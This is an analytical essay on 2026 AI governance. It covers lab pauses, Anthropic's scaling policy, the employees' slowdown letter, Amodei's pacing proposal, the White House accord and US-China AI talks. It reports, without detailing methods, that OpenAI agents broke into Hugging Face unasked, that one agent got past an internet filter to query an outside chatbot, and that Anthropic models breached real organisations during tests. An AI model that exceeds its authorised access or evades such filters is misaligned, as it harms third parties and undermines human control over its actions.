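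Governments spend little on their own testing of AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has put its budget at about £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. Congress made up to $10 million available in 2024 for its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest about $730 billion in data centres and other assets in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the British institute's annual budget in a little over an hour.

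Testing a model costs far less than building one, so the gap between spending on the two proves little. If security is the main motive, the country with the leading developers should spend the most to learn whether their models could help terrorists, yet Britain's institute has had a larger budget than its American counterpart. The American figure leaves out tests by the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories and by intelligence agencies, which may explain some of the difference.

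### Anthropic's February policy

Decisions are better evidence than these budgets, especially when the decision-makers named the competitor they had in mind. The clearest early case in 2026 is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

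Anthropic now makes its level of caution depend on the size of its lead, as the leader does in the race model. Its nearest competitors are American, and leads among American models have typically lasted about seven weeks. The company may therefore rarely be far enough ahead to pause, even if chip controls keep Chinese developers far behind.

Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over the military use of Claude on the day the new policy took effect. The company probably did not drop the pledge to please him, because it refused his actual demand two days later.

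### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company imposed a two-week pause on training aimed at deploying its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

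On 20 September another agent got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

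Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Both companies explained these decisions by how their own models had behaved, and neither presented them as a response to a rival. Because the companies compete with each other, however, pausing could still put either one behind. Two weeks is more than a quarter of the time a leading American model typically stays ahead. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end and came within days of Anthropic's release of a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The summer pauses set the companies back less than it might appear, because both were holding back some of their work in the same weeks.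 Both also released new models in the first days of September.

The pauses count against a crude version of the commercial explanation, in which a company cares only about next month's sales. But a company that took a longer view of its profits might have paused to limit its liability and protect its reputation, and these motives could account for most of the pauses. OpenAI's agents had broken into another business, which invites lawsuits, and by the end of September a senator and the Federal Trade Commission were both investigating OpenAI. A model that ignores the limits of its instructions is also hard to sell, because a bank cannot use an agent that might attack another bank.

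The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest of these decisions to explain by embarrassment, because OpenAI found the fault before customers had the model. But customers would probably have found it soon after release. A long delay over a danger that neither customers nor courts were likely to notice would be better evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often writes about Anthropic, says that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

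The US government forced some of the year's delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities. The government was therefore willing to slow its leading developers when it thought a model was dangerous in the wrong hands. This fits the state-centric account well, because the government acted on a security concern and both companies lost sales.

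### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total later reached 1,324. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

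The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research, meaning research done by AI systems. It does not call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter argues that no single company or country can slow down alone. It therefore treats competition between firms and competition between states as parts of one problem.

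Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This would explain why people sign a letter asking for limits on their own work and then carry on with it. The signatures are also weak evidence of what anyone would sacrifice, because an employee who signs gives up nothing until the government acts, and a limit on every developer would leave each company roughly where it stood relative to its competitors.

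### Amodei's proposal

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

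His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second needs the government's help, partly because an agreement among competitors to slow down may break antitrust law.

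Amodei blamed commercial competition for making the risks worse, but argued that slowing down must have limits because of authoritarian states. In his second essay, published in November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants both talks with China and strict chip controls.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two rivals each choose whether to pause or race. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. According to the article, Subversion ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting off the follower's chips does not end it. The article finds a tension between this result and Amodei's emphasis, since he spends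 three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about accidents.

This is a fair criticism of the plan's emphasis, but the chip controls could still help. A follower without enough chips may keep racing but fail to overtake the leader, which would give the leader time for its precautions. The two policies conflict only if the controls make Beijing less willing to talk or more inclined to think Washington invented the danger.

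### How the other leaders replied

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, posted "Dario is right". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

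Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's worries may be sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow. The company was preparing to go public and had just reported two profitable quarters in a row. On this reading, a general slowdown would help Anthropic keep its lead.

The replies give the commercial reading some support. Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest models and wanted limits, while Meta was behind and did not. But Musk's company was also behind, and he agreed with Amodei. Altman also had little reason to want Anthropic to keep its lead. By the autumn, not everyone at Meta shared Zuckerberg's tone. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of superintelligence and that researchers would have to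 leave their "default path". Wang had earlier told Congress, as head of Scale AI, that China was outspending the United States on AI.

President Trump rejected the proposal. He called the fear of AI a "hoax", said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter". Trump and Bessent named China as the source of the danger, whereas the companies had mostly named each other or their own models.

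This fits poorly with the lobbying account. Companies had used the race narrative for years to ask for lighter regulation, but when several of their leaders asked for limits, the president used the same narrative against them. Officials may have learned the argument from the companies, but by September the companies could no longer get them to drop it.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times gave Amodei's essay a commercial interpretation consistent with Wallerstein's theory. According to Alberto, it described the essay as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei did ask for a slowdown in the US combined with barriers against China. However, the US government, which supposedly wanted this hegemony, had just refused his plan.

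### Whether a slower America would lose its lead

Trump's answer depends on the belief that China would overtake the United States if American AI development slowed, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods others have already proved, and sometimes benefit from leaks or theft.

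ChinaTalk concludes that American companies would probably keep their real lead over Chinese developers, and might even widen it, if they delayed releasing new models to test them for longer. With a six-month delay, a Chinese developer might sell a model almost as good as the best American one on the market. But the American companies would have better models in their laboratories, and Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. The American companies would lose revenue, although not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

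Limits on compute would slow a developer more. To use invented numbers, if each year of progress takes four times as much compute as the last, a developer that gave up half its compute would fall six months behind where it would otherwise have been. That would use up nearly the whole American lead, unless Chinese developers also slowed down for lack of new models to copy. ChinaTalk argues that material limits would use up only part of the lead, but this depends on how deep the cuts are.

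Trump thinks the lead is longer. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying in September that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half". A government that believed this and feared an AI disaster could have spent several months on tests without losing its lead. Trump instead gave the lead as his reason for not "putting on brakes". Either he valued the lead for its own sake, as Grieco's formula for relative gains allows, or he did not take the danger seriously. If he thought the danger was a hoax, his refusal is little evidence of whether security or profit drives the rivalry, because a general and a shareholder would both refuse to slow down over a danger they did not believe in.

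### The accord and the states' laws

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

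The accord fits the alliance account, in which the government and the companies need each other. The companies got the government's endorsement, and the government got promises that would not slow anyone down. The accord fits the state-centric account less well. The government had shown with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that it could restrict models, so if it really feared them, it could have done more than accept these promises. It may, however, have thought that restricting individual models was enough.

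Experience with the evaluators suggests how competition can weaken a voluntary promise. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but less than an employee has, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, domestic competition limits safety even at companies that mean well, because evaluators work with more than one company and would need to see the secrets that competitors most want.

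Some US states have chosen binding rules, such as Illinois's audit law, which does not depend on the companies' continued goodwill as the accord does. Audits still have limits, because the auditor needs a standard to apply and some power to act on what it finds. Mowshowitz gives an example from California, where SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to serious risks. He says that Anthropic wrote one framework for that law but really follows a separate policy.

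Some companies have asked for federal regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, according to Reuters, although its president had helped to start a campaign group that supports "pro-AI" candidates. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and would limit how far AI can improve itself without human control. A national law can suit companies if it replaces stricter state laws, but Amodei wants states to stay free to go further. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Both positions would cost Anthropic money, but they would cost its competitors money too.

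### Talks with Beijing

Four days before the accord, Washington had announced a new dialogue with China about the dangers of AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The next exchange was to take place by November.

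On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation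 on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough.

The military understanding goes further than the one President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House put the earlier agreement in writing, and VOA notes that no written statement from Shenzhen includes the new one. Bessent's account also varied. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he speaks first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military operations, and under the second version an army could still let AI choose most of its targets.

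Neither side can easily check the other's compliance, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program decided to launch it. The New Indian Express makes a similar point about limits on AI development. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance, and later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. Nobody can see from outside whether a data centre is training a more powerful model or answering users' questions.

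The promise could still matter in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. A commander who has to wait for a person gives up some of that speed. Liao also warned that officers under pressure may approve whatever the machine recommends, which would keep the promise without giving anyone real control.

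On 20 November Trump seemed to go further, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when talks on them would begin. Days earlier, in Shenzhen, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In the meantime, he had replaced the White House's cyber director because of a growing number of technology outages in the United States, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they disliked the unchecked growth of data centres. Pressure at home may therefore explain his change of tone better than security competition or profit.

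The state-centric account easily explains why the US government is willing to talk to China but refuses to slow down. A hotline, shared testing methods and human control over weapons all reduce the chance of a disaster that both governments fear, without making either fall behind in the race. Bessent made this point when he told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and added that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

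The world-system account can explain the refusal just as well, since a slowdown would have cost a leading American industry revenue. It explains the talks less well, because no large group of companies stood to profit from human control of weapons. The talks were part of a package that included lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a supporter could point out that both governments wanted calm for the sake of trade. That could explain why the leaders were willing to announce an agreement, but not why they chose human control of weapons.

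A guardrail that delayed commercial models in both countries would be a better test of the security and commercial explanations, because the US government would have to choose between preventing a shared disaster and protecting its companies' revenue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but by early December neither had publicly proposed such a guardrail.
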